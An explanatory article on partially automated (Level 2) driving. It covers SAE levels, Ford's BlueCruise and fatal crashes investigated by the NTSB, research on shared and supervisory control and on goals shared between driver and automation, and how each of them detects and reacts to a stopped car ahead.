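# Shared goals, human supervision and cooperative control in partially automated driving

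## What the driver and the automation each do in a partially automated car

A partially automated car steers itself along its lane and controls its own speed while a human driver watches the road. Lane centring uses a camera to find the painted lines and steers the car towards the middle of its lane. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car behind slower traffic to keep a gap. A driver who uses only one of these features still has to steer or control the speed. With both switched on, the driver has little to do with their hands and feet but remains responsible for all of the driving.

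Carmakers sell combined automated steering and speed control under names such as BlueCruise (Ford), Super Cruise (General Motors) and Autopilot (Tesla). "The automation" here means the software and sensors that steer the car and set its speed. "The driver" always means the human in the driving seat, even while the automation is steering.

### A motorway trip

Ford's system is a useful example because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, examined it closely after two fatal crashes. The details below are for the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E and come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

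On the slip road, the driver alone steers, works the pedals, looks for hazards and is responsible for the result. The car may sound a collision warning or brake in an emergency, but only for a moment.

The driver switches the automation on once the car is settled in a lane. The automation engages only if the lane has visible markings on both sides, the car is near the middle, and the driver is looking ahead and putting some force on the wheel. It then steers and controls the accelerator and brakes. The driver has picked the cruising speed and still has to look for hazards.

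A few miles on, the car comes up behind a slow lorry. The automation brakes gently and keeps its following distance for as long as the lorry is ahead. Lane centring only keeps the car in its lane, so if the driver wants to overtake, they check the mirrors and steer out themselves.

The car then reaches roadworks, where the limit drops from 55 to 45 mph. The automation stays on because the lanes are still wide enough and the markings still clear, but it keeps to the old speed. The driver has to slow the car down unless they have also switched on an optional function that takes speed limits from road signs and a stored map. Even with that function on, the driver can choose a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

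Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, such as a stopped car revealed when the vehicle in front swerves aside. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and may still act, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of sensors to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to trigger braking at high speed in the dark. The automation may therefore keep steering down the middle of the lane towards the obstacle, at a steady speed and with no warning, so only the driver can be relied on to see it and brake. In San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, two Ford Mach-Es travelling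 at over 70 mph hit stationary cars at night, and three people died. The NTSB found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the automation before either impact.

At the exit, the driver takes back the wheel and pedals and leaves the motorway. Control of steering and speed has passed between the driver and the automation several times, but the driver has remained responsible throughout, including for looking for hazards. The automation detects other vehicles and brakes for many of them, but the driver may not rely on it to do so. According to Ford's owner's manual, the system "does not relieve you of your responsibility to drive with due care".

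### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the usual scale for classifying such systems in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale's six levels differ in how much of the driving the automation performs. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also uses this scale.

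| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches for hazards and responds | Who steps in when the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver does one, automation the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Automation | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Automation | Automation | Driver, when asked |
| 4 | Automation, in set places or conditions | Automation | Automation |
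| 5 | Automation, everywhere | Automation | Automation |

The trip above was at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road continuously. For the driver, the most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. Muslim, Itoh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* that a Level 3 driver no longer has to monitor the surroundings but must take back control when the system calls for it. A Level 3 driver may therefore read or watch a film.

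Crossing that line demands a lot of the automation. A Level 3 system has to detect that it is nearing its limits while there is still time for a driver who has been looking elsewhere to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which in 2021 became the first Level 3 system offered by a carmaker, gave drivers ten seconds' warning. According to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), it worked only on some German and American motorways, in heavy traffic and good weather, at up to 95 km/h. Mercedes dropped it from its model update in early 2026.

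Level 2 systems offer no such guarantee. The IEA says their drivers must be ready to take over "whenever requested", but this understates what the driver has to do. The automation can request a takeover only if it has detected a problem, and it may not detect the stationary car on the motorway until it is too late. The driver therefore has to notice both the hazard and the automation's failure to detect it.

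### Why hands-free does not mean Level 3

Some Level 2 systems let the driver take both hands off the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. The NTSB classes both as Level 2, and the driver has to watch the road in both. The hands-required mode is not restricted by road type, allows cruising speeds up to 113 mph, and monitors the driver by tracking gaze and sensing force on the steering wheel. The hands-free mode works only on certain limited-access highways that have been mapped in detail, at up to 80 mph, and monitors only the driver's gaze. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the system drops back to the hands-required mode.

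Mercedes's newest system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can take a car from door to door through city streets, which is far more than lane centring and adaptive cruise control can do, but it is still a Level 2 system. According to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, the driver has to keep both hands on the wheel and pay attention. The level depends on whether the driver may stop watching, not on the position of the hands or the range of manoeuvres.

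Marketing makes the levels harder to tell apart because the industry now calls hands-free systems "Level 2+", a term outside the six-level scale. "Eyes-off" is a more reliable sign of Level 3 than "hands-free". General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

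### How common partial automation is

The most detailed US count comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Nine manufacturers with about 80% of the US market took part; Tesla did not. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) reports lane centring on 54% of their 2023 models, up from 0.8% in the 2015 model year, and adaptive cruise control on 68%, up from 4.7%.

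The NTSB concludes from these figures that more than half of those manufacturers' new vehicles are capable of Level 2, reasoning that a car with lane centring also has adaptive cruise control. PARTS's own Level 2 category, for systems that combine the two, covers only 34% of 2023 models. The figures probably differ because of how the manufacturers classified their cars, since some fit lane centring as an independent feature and others as part of a combined system. Probably between a third and a little over half of these new cars could do what the car on the motorway trip did.

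Those numbers are now three years old, and the partnership has not updated them. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a crash study published in August 2026, still uses equipment data that stop at vehicles built by July 2023. The IEA estimates that about half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Most of these systems require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Hands-free systems were on 10% of the cars sold in China that year and 6% of those sold in the United States. China also seems to be ahead on Level 2 generally. China Daily cites a government figure that 62.58% of new passenger cars there had Level 2 systems in January to July, most likely of 2025.

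These figures are shares of new cars, and a new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles in use, according to HLDI, a research body funded by American insurers. Drivers also may not use the systems they have, and figures on use are scarcer. Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Says Hands-Free Driving Is Up 88%* reports Ford's own data, which show that hands-free miles rose 88% in 2025, when the company also put half a million more BlueCruise cars on the road.

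### Navigation, guidance and control

The SAE levels divide driving by who performs it. Researchers who study how people and machines work together also divide it by time scale, into three layers. Navigation is choosing the route. Guidance is choosing a manoeuvre, such as overtaking a lorry or staying behind it. Control is the second-by-second adjustment of steering and speed to carry out the manoeuvre. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) rank the layers by urgency, from route choices that can wait for minutes to steering corrections that must be made immediately.

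Other authors call the same layers strategic, tactical and operational. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* that SAE excludes the strategic layer from its definition of the driving task. A car's SAE level therefore doesn't indicate who picks the route.

On the motorway trip, the driver handled navigation and nearly all of the guidance, deciding where to go, when to overtake and when to slow for the roadworks, while the automation handled control. That division is shifting. According to DeMattia, the hands-free motorway system that Mercedes will bring to the United States in spring 2027 can change lanes, overtake, merge and take exits without the driver's input. The system is still SAE Level 2, but it also takes over much of the guidance, leaving the driver to choose the destination and keep watch.

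### Supervisory, traded and shared control

Two partners can divide a task at any of these layers in several ways, and the terms for these arrangements date back to work on remotely operated machines in the 1970s. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank first defined shared control in 1978 as "human and machine working on the same task and at the same time", as quoted by Marcano and colleagues. In traded control, the human and machine work on the same task at different times. In supervisory control, the human watches the machine perform the task and intervenes when needed.

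Flemisch and colleagues explain the differences with the example of two people carrying a table across a room. The two share control because both bear the weight, both influence where the table goes, and each can feel through the table what the other is doing. A third person stands by, sees the whole room and calls out "turn around" or "you first". This person influences the manoeuvre without touching the table, and so takes part only at the guidance layer. Engineers mostly keep the term "shared control" for partners who act physically on the same thing, so they would not usually apply it to the third person, even if the carriers obeyed every word.

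A machine can take the place of one of the carriers. A plain wagon would take some of the weight without controlling anything, but a wagon that has sensors and steers away from obstacles by itself would share control of the table with the remaining carrier.

A driver using partial automation is mostly in the position of the third person, who directs the carriers of the table. The driver's job is harder because it requires being ready to take control at speed whenever the automation is about to cause a crash, while the third person only has to speak. Flemisch and colleagues describe the supervisor as someone who perceives and thinks but does not yet act, and who takes control from the other partner on seeing something dangerous. They therefore treat supervisory control as a special form of traded control, whereas Sheridan and Verplank had treated shared control as one mode of supervisory control.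 This is a difference in terminology, and the driver's duties are the same under both schemes.

Real cars do not fit these terms perfectly. Marcano and colleagues class most of the advanced systems on sale as traded control, in which either the automation or the driver steers. But in Ford's hands-free mode, the driver can turn the wheel a little without switching the automation off, provided the car stays in its lane, and the two then steer together. With adaptive cruise control alone, the driver steers while the automation sets the speed. Some researchers have counted dividing the task this way as a kind of shared control, but most do not, because the driver and the automation are doing different things. Flemisch and colleagues allow for control to be shared at one layer and traded at another, and they class all of these arrangements as cooperation, by which they mean working together towards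 common goals.

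## What it means for a driver and the automation to share a goal

A driver and the automation easily agree on the overall goal of a trip. Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, describe cooperative driving as two partners striving for a common goal, which can be as basic as reaching the destination safely. Disagreements arise over smaller decisions, such as the choice of lane, the size of a gap or whether to overtake. An account of cooperation in a car therefore has to cover short-term disagreements between partners who share a destination.

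### Hoc's and Piaget's accounts of cooperation

Much of the research on this subject starts from a definition of cooperation that the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc set out in papers of 1996 and 2001. Two agents cooperate when they meet two minimal conditions. First, each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Second, each tries to manage that interference to help the other's activities or "the common task when it exists" (quoted in Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, 2008, *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control*).

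Hoc's phrase "when it exists" allows for cooperation between agents who have no common task. Two drivers merging at a junction are going to different places, but they cooperate if one slows down to let the other in.

Hoc, Young and Blosseville (2009) applied the idea to cars in *Cooperation between drivers and automation*. They treat the driver and the automation as separate agents that pursue their own goals while trying to help with a common task. Interference between them can be positive, as when each checks the other, or negative, as when they conflict. For example, a collision warning that makes the driver look up is positive interference, while a steering correction that resists a driver swerving round a pothole is negative.

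Earlier models, including Sheridan and Verplank's, mainly described which tasks the human performs and which the machine performs. Such a list shows that the automation controls the speed and the driver looks for hazards, but not what happens when the driver has seen a hazard and the automation is still holding its speed. Hoc's definition addresses that kind of situation.

Work on shared driving also borrows from the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicle* (Sentouh, Popieul and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 1977 passage in which Piaget wrote that to cooperate in action is to "operate in common". By this he meant that the partners use new operations to adjust the ones each is already performing, and so coordinate them all in a single system. An operation here is any step of perceiving, judging, deciding or acting. When two people carry a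 table and one slows down at a doorway, the other shortens their stride, which is a new operation made only because of the partner. Similarly, a driver who has learned that the automation ignores a lower speed limit at roadworks reaches for the speed control before the car gets to the sign.

Neither account requires the partners to perform identical operations. Hoc's conditions concern how the agents affect each other, not how each one works. Piaget's partners would have little to adjust if they were doing the same thing in the same way. Guiost and colleagues, who build support tools for air traffic controllers, describe two kinds of cooperation. Agents of equal ability can split a large job or work separately and compare answers, while agents of different abilities divide a job according to what each can do. Partially automated driving mostly fits the second description. The automation can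 hold a following distance for hours, and the driver can recognise a stationary car that the automation may miss.

### A slow lorry and an exit in two kilometres

Suppose a car has come up behind a lorry doing 80 km/h. The driver has set a cruising speed of 110 km/h and plans to leave the motorway at an exit 2 km ahead. If the car stays behind the lorry, it reaches the exit in 90 seconds. At 110 km/h it would need about 65 seconds, so overtaking can save at most 25 seconds. Passing the lorry would take about 500 metres, assuming gentle acceleration and a two-second gap at either end, and the car would then have to return to the lorry's lane in time for the exit.

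In the simplest case, the driver and the automation have the same goal at every layer. The route takes the exit, both partners are staying behind the lorry, and the gap suits the driver. They can still interfere with each other. Sentouh and colleagues describe a French research car in which pressing the brake pedal beyond a small threshold switched off whichever automatic mode was running. In such a car, a driver who dabs the brake out of caution suddenly has to control the speed, although the shared goal hasn't changed.

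The driver and the automation may instead agree about the exit but differ over the manoeuvre. Suppose a lorry is holding the car 30 km/h below its set speed. An automation that can overtake by itself, like Mercedes's system for 2027, might begin to pull out, while the driver thinks saving 25 seconds is not worth the risk of missing the exit. This disagreement could not arise in a car with only lane centring and adaptive cruise control, because the car cannot overtake by itself and any goal at the guidance layer comes from the driver. More capable automation reduces the driver's work, but it also brings more goals that can differ from the driver's.

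Some evidence on this kind of mismatch comes from air traffic control, where controllers and their software share the goal of keeping aircraft apart. Guiost and colleagues report that controllers using one experimental system had trouble resolving conflicts between aircraft when their strategy clashed with the system's. The successor system left the strategy to the controllers and calculated a solution to fit it. In a trial with twice the real volume of traffic, the safety alarm for converging aircraft never went off. Guiost and colleagues also summarise experiments by Endsley and Kaber (1999) on a complex control task modelled on air traffic control. People and machines performed best when the person chose the solution and the machine carried it out. When the two shared the choice, they did worse than when either chose alone. Motorway driving is faster and less formal than air traffic control,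 so the lesson carries over only loosely. Still, it suggests that one partner should choose the manoeuvre behind the lorry and that the other should know which of them is choosing.

A subtler disagreement arises when both partners stay behind the lorry but weigh speed, comfort and risk differently. At 80 km/h, a one-second gap is 22 metres and a two-second gap is 44. The driver may want the longer gap to see the exit sign past the lorry, while the automation keeps to the shorter one. Drivers' priorities also change. Altendorf and colleagues point to earlier work by Groeger, who described drivers as having several goals at once, such as safety, speed and saving fuel, that can conflict at any time. Rain or a sleeping child in the back may be enough to change how a driver weighs them. Engineers often express the automation's priorities as a cost function, a formula that scores how far an outcome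 falls short of a goal and how much effort it took.

Finally, the driver's goal may change. Suppose that 1 km before the planned exit, a passenger asks to stop at the services beyond it. Lane centring alone follows no route, so it will continue past the slip road, as the driver now wants. An automation that follows a route and takes exits by itself will prepare to leave the motorway. In that case the driver and the automation have different destinations, though neither has made a mistake, and at 80 km/h the driver has 45 seconds to correct the mismatch.

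### Compatible goals and values

Flemisch and colleagues list "compatible goal and value systems" among the features that contribute to good cooperation between people and machines, along with each partner's ability to predict the other and some way of settling conflicts. They treat cooperation as a cluster concept, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game". Such a concept is hard to define strictly, but one can list the features that generally matter. A partnership that is weak on one feature may therefore still be cooperative. If one partner falls too far short on these features, though, the two may share control of the car without really cooperating.

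Two goals are compatible, even if they are not identical, when a single outcome can satisfy both. Adaptive cruise control aims for 110 km/h only when the lane ahead is clear, so its goal is compatible with that of a driver who is content to stay behind a lorry. Overtaking the lorry and staying behind it are incompatible goals because the car cannot do both. Values can be understood as what determines how goals are ranked when they conflict, such as how much risk of missing an exit is acceptable to save 25 seconds. Two partners might have the same goals but disagree about how to rank them.

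Altendorf and colleagues, a group that includes Flemisch, add that the partners may differ in their values and in how they perceive and assess the situation. Both kinds of difference can lead to the same behaviour. A driver who brakes behind the lorry may prefer a longer gap, or may have seen a queue on the slip road that the car's sensors have not detected. A longer gap setting would suit the driver's preference but do little about the queue. Designers who treat all braking as a preference will sometimes adjust the automation's values when the problem was its information.

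### Where the automation's goals come from

The driver chooses some of the automation's goals through its settings. On the Ford system described earlier, the driver can set the cruising speed, even above the legal limit. A driver in a hurry can therefore pass on part of the goal of arriving sooner by setting a higher speed.

Carmakers fix other trade-offs, and the driver may never hear of them. Ford's decision about stationary objects at high speed is a judgement about values as well as sensors, since it accepts some missed obstacles in return for fewer needless stops. Uber's engineers made a comparable choice for the experimental car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, the software detected the woman six seconds before impact and changed its classification of her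 several times. To avoid braking for false alarms, the engineers had designed it to hold back emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the safety driver was not paying adequate attention. Everyone involved shared the general aim of not hitting a pedestrian, but the way the software ranked a false alarm against a missed person mattered more.

Learned behaviour is harder to inspect. A system trained on recordings of human driving learns from them how closely to follow and how readily to change lanes, and there may be no single line of code or menu setting that specifies the trade-off behind this behaviour. Its makers can test it to find out what it tends to do, but they may not be able to predict what it will do behind a particular lorry.

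The driver can also change the automation's goals while the car is moving. In the French research car, one mode controlled only the speed and the gap, following the driver's instructions and the rules of the road. The driver could change mode with a button, and could cancel automatic driving by braking, pushing the accelerator past a stiff point or turning the wheel hard. With these actions, the driver tells the automation to stop what it is doing but gives it little information about what to do instead.

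*SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a research framework for combining human and automated driving plans, is an attempt to close that gap. When the driver intervenes, the software estimates what the driver intends, then uses that estimate, the scene and the automation's own plan to pick the most suitable and safest course. It merges the two plans at the level of abstract goals, closer to "be in the exit lane" than to a steering angle. The framework also allows for people following traffic rules flexibly. However, the driver's intentions are uncertain. A driver who steers towards the hard shoulder might be taking the exit early or avoiding debris, which call for different kinds of help.

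### Changing the goal during a trip

Drivers usually give a car a new goal at short notice by taking over. *Find My Friend* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2024) compared taking over with some alternatives in two driving-simulator studies. The simulated car was more capable than a Level 2 car and drove itself along a city street at 40 km/h. Participants gave it a photograph of a "friend", who then appeared among the pedestrians 110 to 350 metres ahead, beside a parking space. The new goal was to stop there. At that speed, the car would reach the friend in roughly 10 to 30 seconds.

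In the first study, the driver spotted the friend before the car did. The participant either took over and parked by hand or pressed a button, which stood in for a glance and a spoken command, to have the car park itself. In the second study, the car found the friend first and either asked for approval before changing its destination or announced the discovery and drove there. In each study, every participant tried both methods with three displays. The simplest showed what the car had found and was doing, the next added reasons, and the fullest also added predictions and an estimate of the car's certainty. All participants were aged between 18 and 31. The second study had 31 participants. The paper reports 28 for the first, but its statistical tests imply 31.

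When the driver saw the friend first, participants were more satisfied with commanding the car than with taking over (p = 0.023). They also found commanding less demanding on their eyes and less hurried. Commanding the car did not significantly increase their trust in it or reduce their sense of conflict with it.

When the car detected the friend first, participants were about equally satisfied whether it asked them or went ahead without asking. Being asked took more visual effort and was more stressful, but it made participants feel more strongly that driver and car depended on each other. The interviews help explain why satisfaction was similar. One participant said that with no say, "I would feel completely controlled without any initiative of my own." Another found it bothersome to watch the road and answer the car's questions at the same time. In both studies, participants trusted the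 car more with the fullest display.

The results are reasonable evidence that people would rather tell a car about a new goal than take the wheel to carry it out. They are much weaker evidence about disagreement between driver and car. The experimenters had chosen the goal, so the participants had no reason to object to it, and the car never drove off towards the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a reason the second study found no difference in conflict. They also did not test whether the fuller displays made people trust the car too much, and each run lasted only about 72 seconds.

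In the general scheme, if the driver ignores the car's request for approval, the car goes ahead with the new destination. In the experiment, participants had to press a button to approve. A driver who doesn't answer may have no objection, or may not have heard the question. A car behind the lorry that treated silence as consent could take the exit while the driver was still working out what it had asked.

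A car's question to the driver also affects the answer. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, considers Level 3 cars that can reason about goals, remember earlier trips, clarify a request and explain a manoeuvre. Feng argues that such a car helps shape the human behaviour it observes. A driver who says yes to "Shall I take this exit?" might never have thought of that exit without the question, so the reply is not reliable evidence of what the driver wanted before the car asked.

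### Whether software can have goals at all

A sceptic could object that talk of shared goals is only a figure of speech, because the software has no goals to share. A lane-centring program does not want to be in the middle of the lane or to reach the destination, and it would steer the same way if the car carried cargo instead of people.

The objection is right that the automation doesn't want anything, but whether this rules out a shared goal depends on what having a goal requires. *Interacting with Machines* (Schmidt and Loidolt, 2023) argues for a deliberately thin notion of agency, on which a machine is an agent if it takes over control of some part of a situation. A hammer does not qualify, and neither does a wind-up toy, which moves but processes no information. An electric toy car programmed to steer in certain ways in certain circumstances does qualify, in a limited sense, because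 it operates by rules and can fail to meet the norms they set. Lane centring clearly qualifies too, because the system fails to meet such a norm if the car wanders over the line, even though it has no desire to stay in the lane.

Schmidt and Loidolt chose the thin notion because a stricter one, which counted only conscious, intentional action, would make machines tools by definition and end the discussion too early. A sceptic might answer that a looser definition biases the argument the other way. However that dispute is settled, the thin notion is useful to drivers. A driver who knows that the automation is regulating towards a set speed and the middle of the lane can predict what it will do at roadworks and tell whether it is working properly.

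The sceptic has a better case against the other half of Hoc's definition, which says that each partner tries to manage the interference. A driver can see that the automation is about to do something unhelpful, work out why and adapt. Simple automation responds much more crudely, for example by switching itself off when the driver brakes. Hoc conceded that the symmetry of his definition "can be only partly satisfied". Flemisch and colleagues draw on a distinction between know-how, the ability to do the task, and know-how-to-cooperate, the ability to build up a model of the partner, identify common goals and make the partner's work easier. Lane centring has the know-how to steer, but its model of the driver may cover only whether their eyes are on the road and their hands on the wheel.

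The sceptic's objection also overlooks that goals in the thin sense, such as lane position, speed and distance to the vehicle ahead, are stand-ins for a safe trip. A car that holds its lane and set speed until it hits a stationary vehicle has met both targets but failed to provide the safe trip the driver cares about. The automation and the driver can therefore match perfectly at the control layer while only the driver and the engineers who picked the targets have the larger goal in mind.

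### Tool or teammate

If the larger goal belongs to the engineers, one could describe the automation as just a tool that carries out their aims. This description helps keep the driver's expectations modest. Schmidt and Loidolt note that people expect a partner to share some of their goals, to be trustworthy, to respect agreements and to be capable of the agreed role. Calling a machine a partner may therefore lead people to credit it with qualities it lacks. For someone supervising a Level 2 car, the most dangerous such mistake would be to assume that the car will always warn them when it can't handle a situation.

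The argument for the teammate view is mostly about design. Lee, Rheem and colleagues (2023), in *Teaming with Your Car*, recommend it for thinking about the design of highly automated vehicles, and analyse the relationship in terms of coordination, cooperation and collaboration. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, likewise describe driving as cooperation between a human driver and a machine driver. The most practical reason comes from Hoc and colleagues, who suggest that many of the psychological problems of in-car automation come from poor communication between the human and the machine. A designer who thinks of the car as a teammate, rather than as a tool that only has to work, is more likely to ask whether the driver can tell that the car is about to pull out from behind the lorry.

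Once a device starts manoeuvres such as overtaking without being told to, its user needs to know what it will do next as well as what state it is in. This distinguishes it from a fuel gauge, which defenders of the tool view can fairly cite as a good tool that communicates without being a colleague.

Schmidt and Loidolt take a middle position. They call it collaboration when a human and a machine share an overall goal that the human has defined, and people have anticipated and programmed everything the machine might do. If people have not fully anticipated the machine's behaviour, they call it cooperation. Both count as weak partnership. They reserve strong, social partnership for beings who are broadly on a par, and model it on the relationship between two people. On this scheme, conventional lane centring collaborates with the driver, while a car that has learned to drive through city streets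 comes closer to cooperating. Neither is a partner in the way a human co-driver would be. The scheme needs some care when applied to cars, because at least two people define the goal. The driver chose the exit, and an engineer decided years earlier when the car should not brake.

Parks approaches the dispute through the ethics of care, which judges an arrangement by whether someone notices and responds to the needs of the people it affects. Parks argues that automation should serve as a "care prosthesis" that extends a person's ability to do this. A prosthetic limb is valuable because it gives its owner back the power to act, "not because it can walk away on its own". Similarly, sensors that pick out a cyclist in the driver's blind spot extend the driver's attention. The Uber car's sensors also detected someone in danger, but neither the software nor the safety driver responded to her as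 a person who needed the car to stop. Parks considers autonomy genuinely shared only if the machine's computing ability is combined with human attentiveness and someone remains answerable for the result.

The comparison with an artificial leg works well for warnings but less well for lane centring. The wearer does not have to watch the leg for dangerous mistakes, whereas the driver of a partially automated car has to monitor the automation for as long as it is on. A supervised machine that usually performs well but occasionally fails without warning does not fit neatly into the category of tool or teammate. Drivers have safer expectations when they think of it as a tool, though designers get more useful questions from treating it as a teammate.

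Few experiments have tested whether drivers perform better with a car designed as a teammate. *Is My Car My Teammate?* notes the shortage of studies that measure how well a driver and an automated car perform as a team, and its own experiment had fourteen participants.

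## How the driver and the automation do the same task differently

Suppose a partially automated car is travelling at 110 km/h on a dark motorway, following another car at a steady distance. The car in front swerves into the next lane, revealing a third car stopped in the lane ahead, a situation engineers call a cut-out. The driver and the automation share the goal of not hitting the stopped car, but they go through different steps between detecting it and braking, and they tend to fail at different points.

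Neither the driver nor the automation has much time to react. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, uses cut-outs that leave two or three seconds before a collision with a stopped car, according to the NTSB. At 110 km/h, a car travels 92 metres in three seconds. Hard braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared) takes 58 metres to stop it, so the driver or the automation has to recognise the danger and start braking within 1.1 seconds. If the stopped car appears only two seconds ahead, they have a tenth of a second, and steering round it is the only realistic way to avoid a collision.

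### Sensing

The Ford Mach-E has a camera at the top of the windscreen, a mid-range radar behind the middle of the front bumper and four short-range radars at the corners. A radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes to measure distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed directly, even in the dark. Radar is much worse at detecting shape, and many car radars can barely measure an object's height. A camera captures shapes, lane lines and brake lights, but it needs light, and the software has to estimate distance from the picture. Combining data from the two, which engineers call fusion, gives a better estimate of what each object is and where it is.

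A driver sees sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so a glance at a mirror or navigation screen takes their eyes off the road, while the camera and radar keep working. However, an attentive driver picks up a wide range of clues. They may see brake lights through the windows of the car in front, or hazard lights reflected in a crash barrier, before the stopped car is visible.

Drivers recognise that a distant car is stationary mainly by looming, the growth of its image on the retina. Looming is weak at long range because the rate of growth is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. To a driver travelling at 110 km/h, a stopped car 1.8 metres wide appears to widen by about 0.1 degrees per second at 180 metres and 0.4 degrees per second at 90 metres. At night, a driver can therefore mistake a stopped car for a slow one until it is quite close.

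### Recognising a stopped car

Radar has difficulty with the same car for a different reason. Seen from a moving car, everything fixed to the ground approaches at the same speed, so the software can use closing speed to tell a moving vehicle from signs, bridges and barriers, but not a stopped one. For a stopped vehicle it has to rely on position, which gets less certain with distance. At 150 metres, an error of one and a half degrees shifts an object's measured position sideways by almost four metres, enough to put a roadside sign in the middle of the lane.

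The camera can resolve the uncertainty if the software recognises the object in the image as a vehicle. Ford's software gives each combined detection a confidence score from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The collision warning has no minimum score, and radar alone can trigger it, but only for a moving object. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a never-moving vehicle, even if the sensors detect it.

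Two seconds before impact in the Philadelphia crash, the system was tracking a moving car 71 metres ahead and nearly five metres to the right, probably one that had just swerved round the stopped vehicles. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system logged "No vehicle". The stopped car first appears in the log at 0.4 seconds, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. Yet an image the forward camera saved one second before impact shows a vehicle in the lane about 30 metres ahead, with what looks like a person beside it. The camera had captured the stopped car, but the software had not identified it as a threat. The NTSB could not establish whether this was a cut-out from the driver's point of view, because the log covers only the last two seconds.

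People rely partly on expectation to recognise hazards, so they spot them quickly when hazards are common and often miss them when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies that used short clips of driving scenes. In the study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), half the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers needed only a quarter to half a second of footage to reach 80% accuracy. In the study by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver in rush-hour traffic expects queues and is ready for brake lights, but a stopped car on an empty motorway at three in the morning is about as rare as the hazards in the second study.

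### Predicting

The simplest way for software to predict a collision is to calculate the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. The prediction is useful only if the software chooses the right object. Two seconds before the Philadelphia impact, the logged time to collision was 7.3 seconds, because the software had calculated it for the car that was moving out of the way.

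Drivers can also infer hazards from other people's behaviour. A car that swerves for no visible reason has probably swerved to avoid something, so an alert driver may lift off the accelerator before seeing what it is. Conventional adaptive cruise control instead accelerates towards its set speed when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, because it registers the path as clear. This may be why the Ford in Philadelphia gained 1.6 mph in its last 1.2 seconds, although the NTSB describes its speed as steady.

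### Choosing and acting

The automation has few options. It can brake gently through the cruise control or hard through the separate emergency system, while lane centring keeps steering down the middle of the lane. A driver can brake, swerve or do both, and can judge whether the next lane or the hard shoulder is the better escape. These extra options also give the driver more ways to fail. The driver who swerved round the stopped cars in Philadelphia missed them, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

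The car brakes within a fraction of a second of the software's request, whereas a driver first has to move a foot to the brake pedal. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator study of manual driving, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short glance inside the car and 2 seconds after a longer one. In the three-second cut-out, a driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds hits the stopped car at about 51 km/h, and one who starts after 2 seconds hits it at about 76 km/h.

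### Written rules and learned driving

Older driving software is a chain of separate programs. One finds lane lines and vehicles, another tracks them, and a planner applies rules engineers wrote, such as the time to collision at which to brake. Ford's 65 mph limit is one such rule. The program that recognises vehicles is often a neural network trained on many labelled pictures, but written rules determine how the car responds.

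Newer systems extend the training to the driving itself. A network trained on a very large number of recorded trips turns camera images into a path and a speed, sometimes in a single step. If the recordings include enough cut-outs, the network may learn to slow down when the car in front swerves, as a careful driver would, without engineers having to write a rule for it.

As with other learned behaviour, nobody can look up whether a system has learned to handle stopped cars on fast, clear roads. Such cars are rare in ordinary recordings, so a network may have had little to learn from. A driver could memorise a written rule about 65 mph, but a learned system may have no boundary that simple. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that as driving systems rely more on complex AI, their internal reasoning often diverges from what people expect. Learned systems may fail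 less often than older ones, but their remaining failures may be harder for a driver to anticipate.

### How each partner can catch the other's mistakes

Because their operations differ, the driver and the automation make different errors. If the car in front brakes while the driver is reading a road sign, the automation slows down because it has been tracking that car continuously. If the car in front swerves around a stopped one, the driver may work out what is happening before the software has confirmed the stopped car. In *Hands and Feet Free Driving*, Banks and Stanton analyse the driver and the car's subsystems as one network and ask which part holds which information. In such a network, one part can make up for another's poor awareness.

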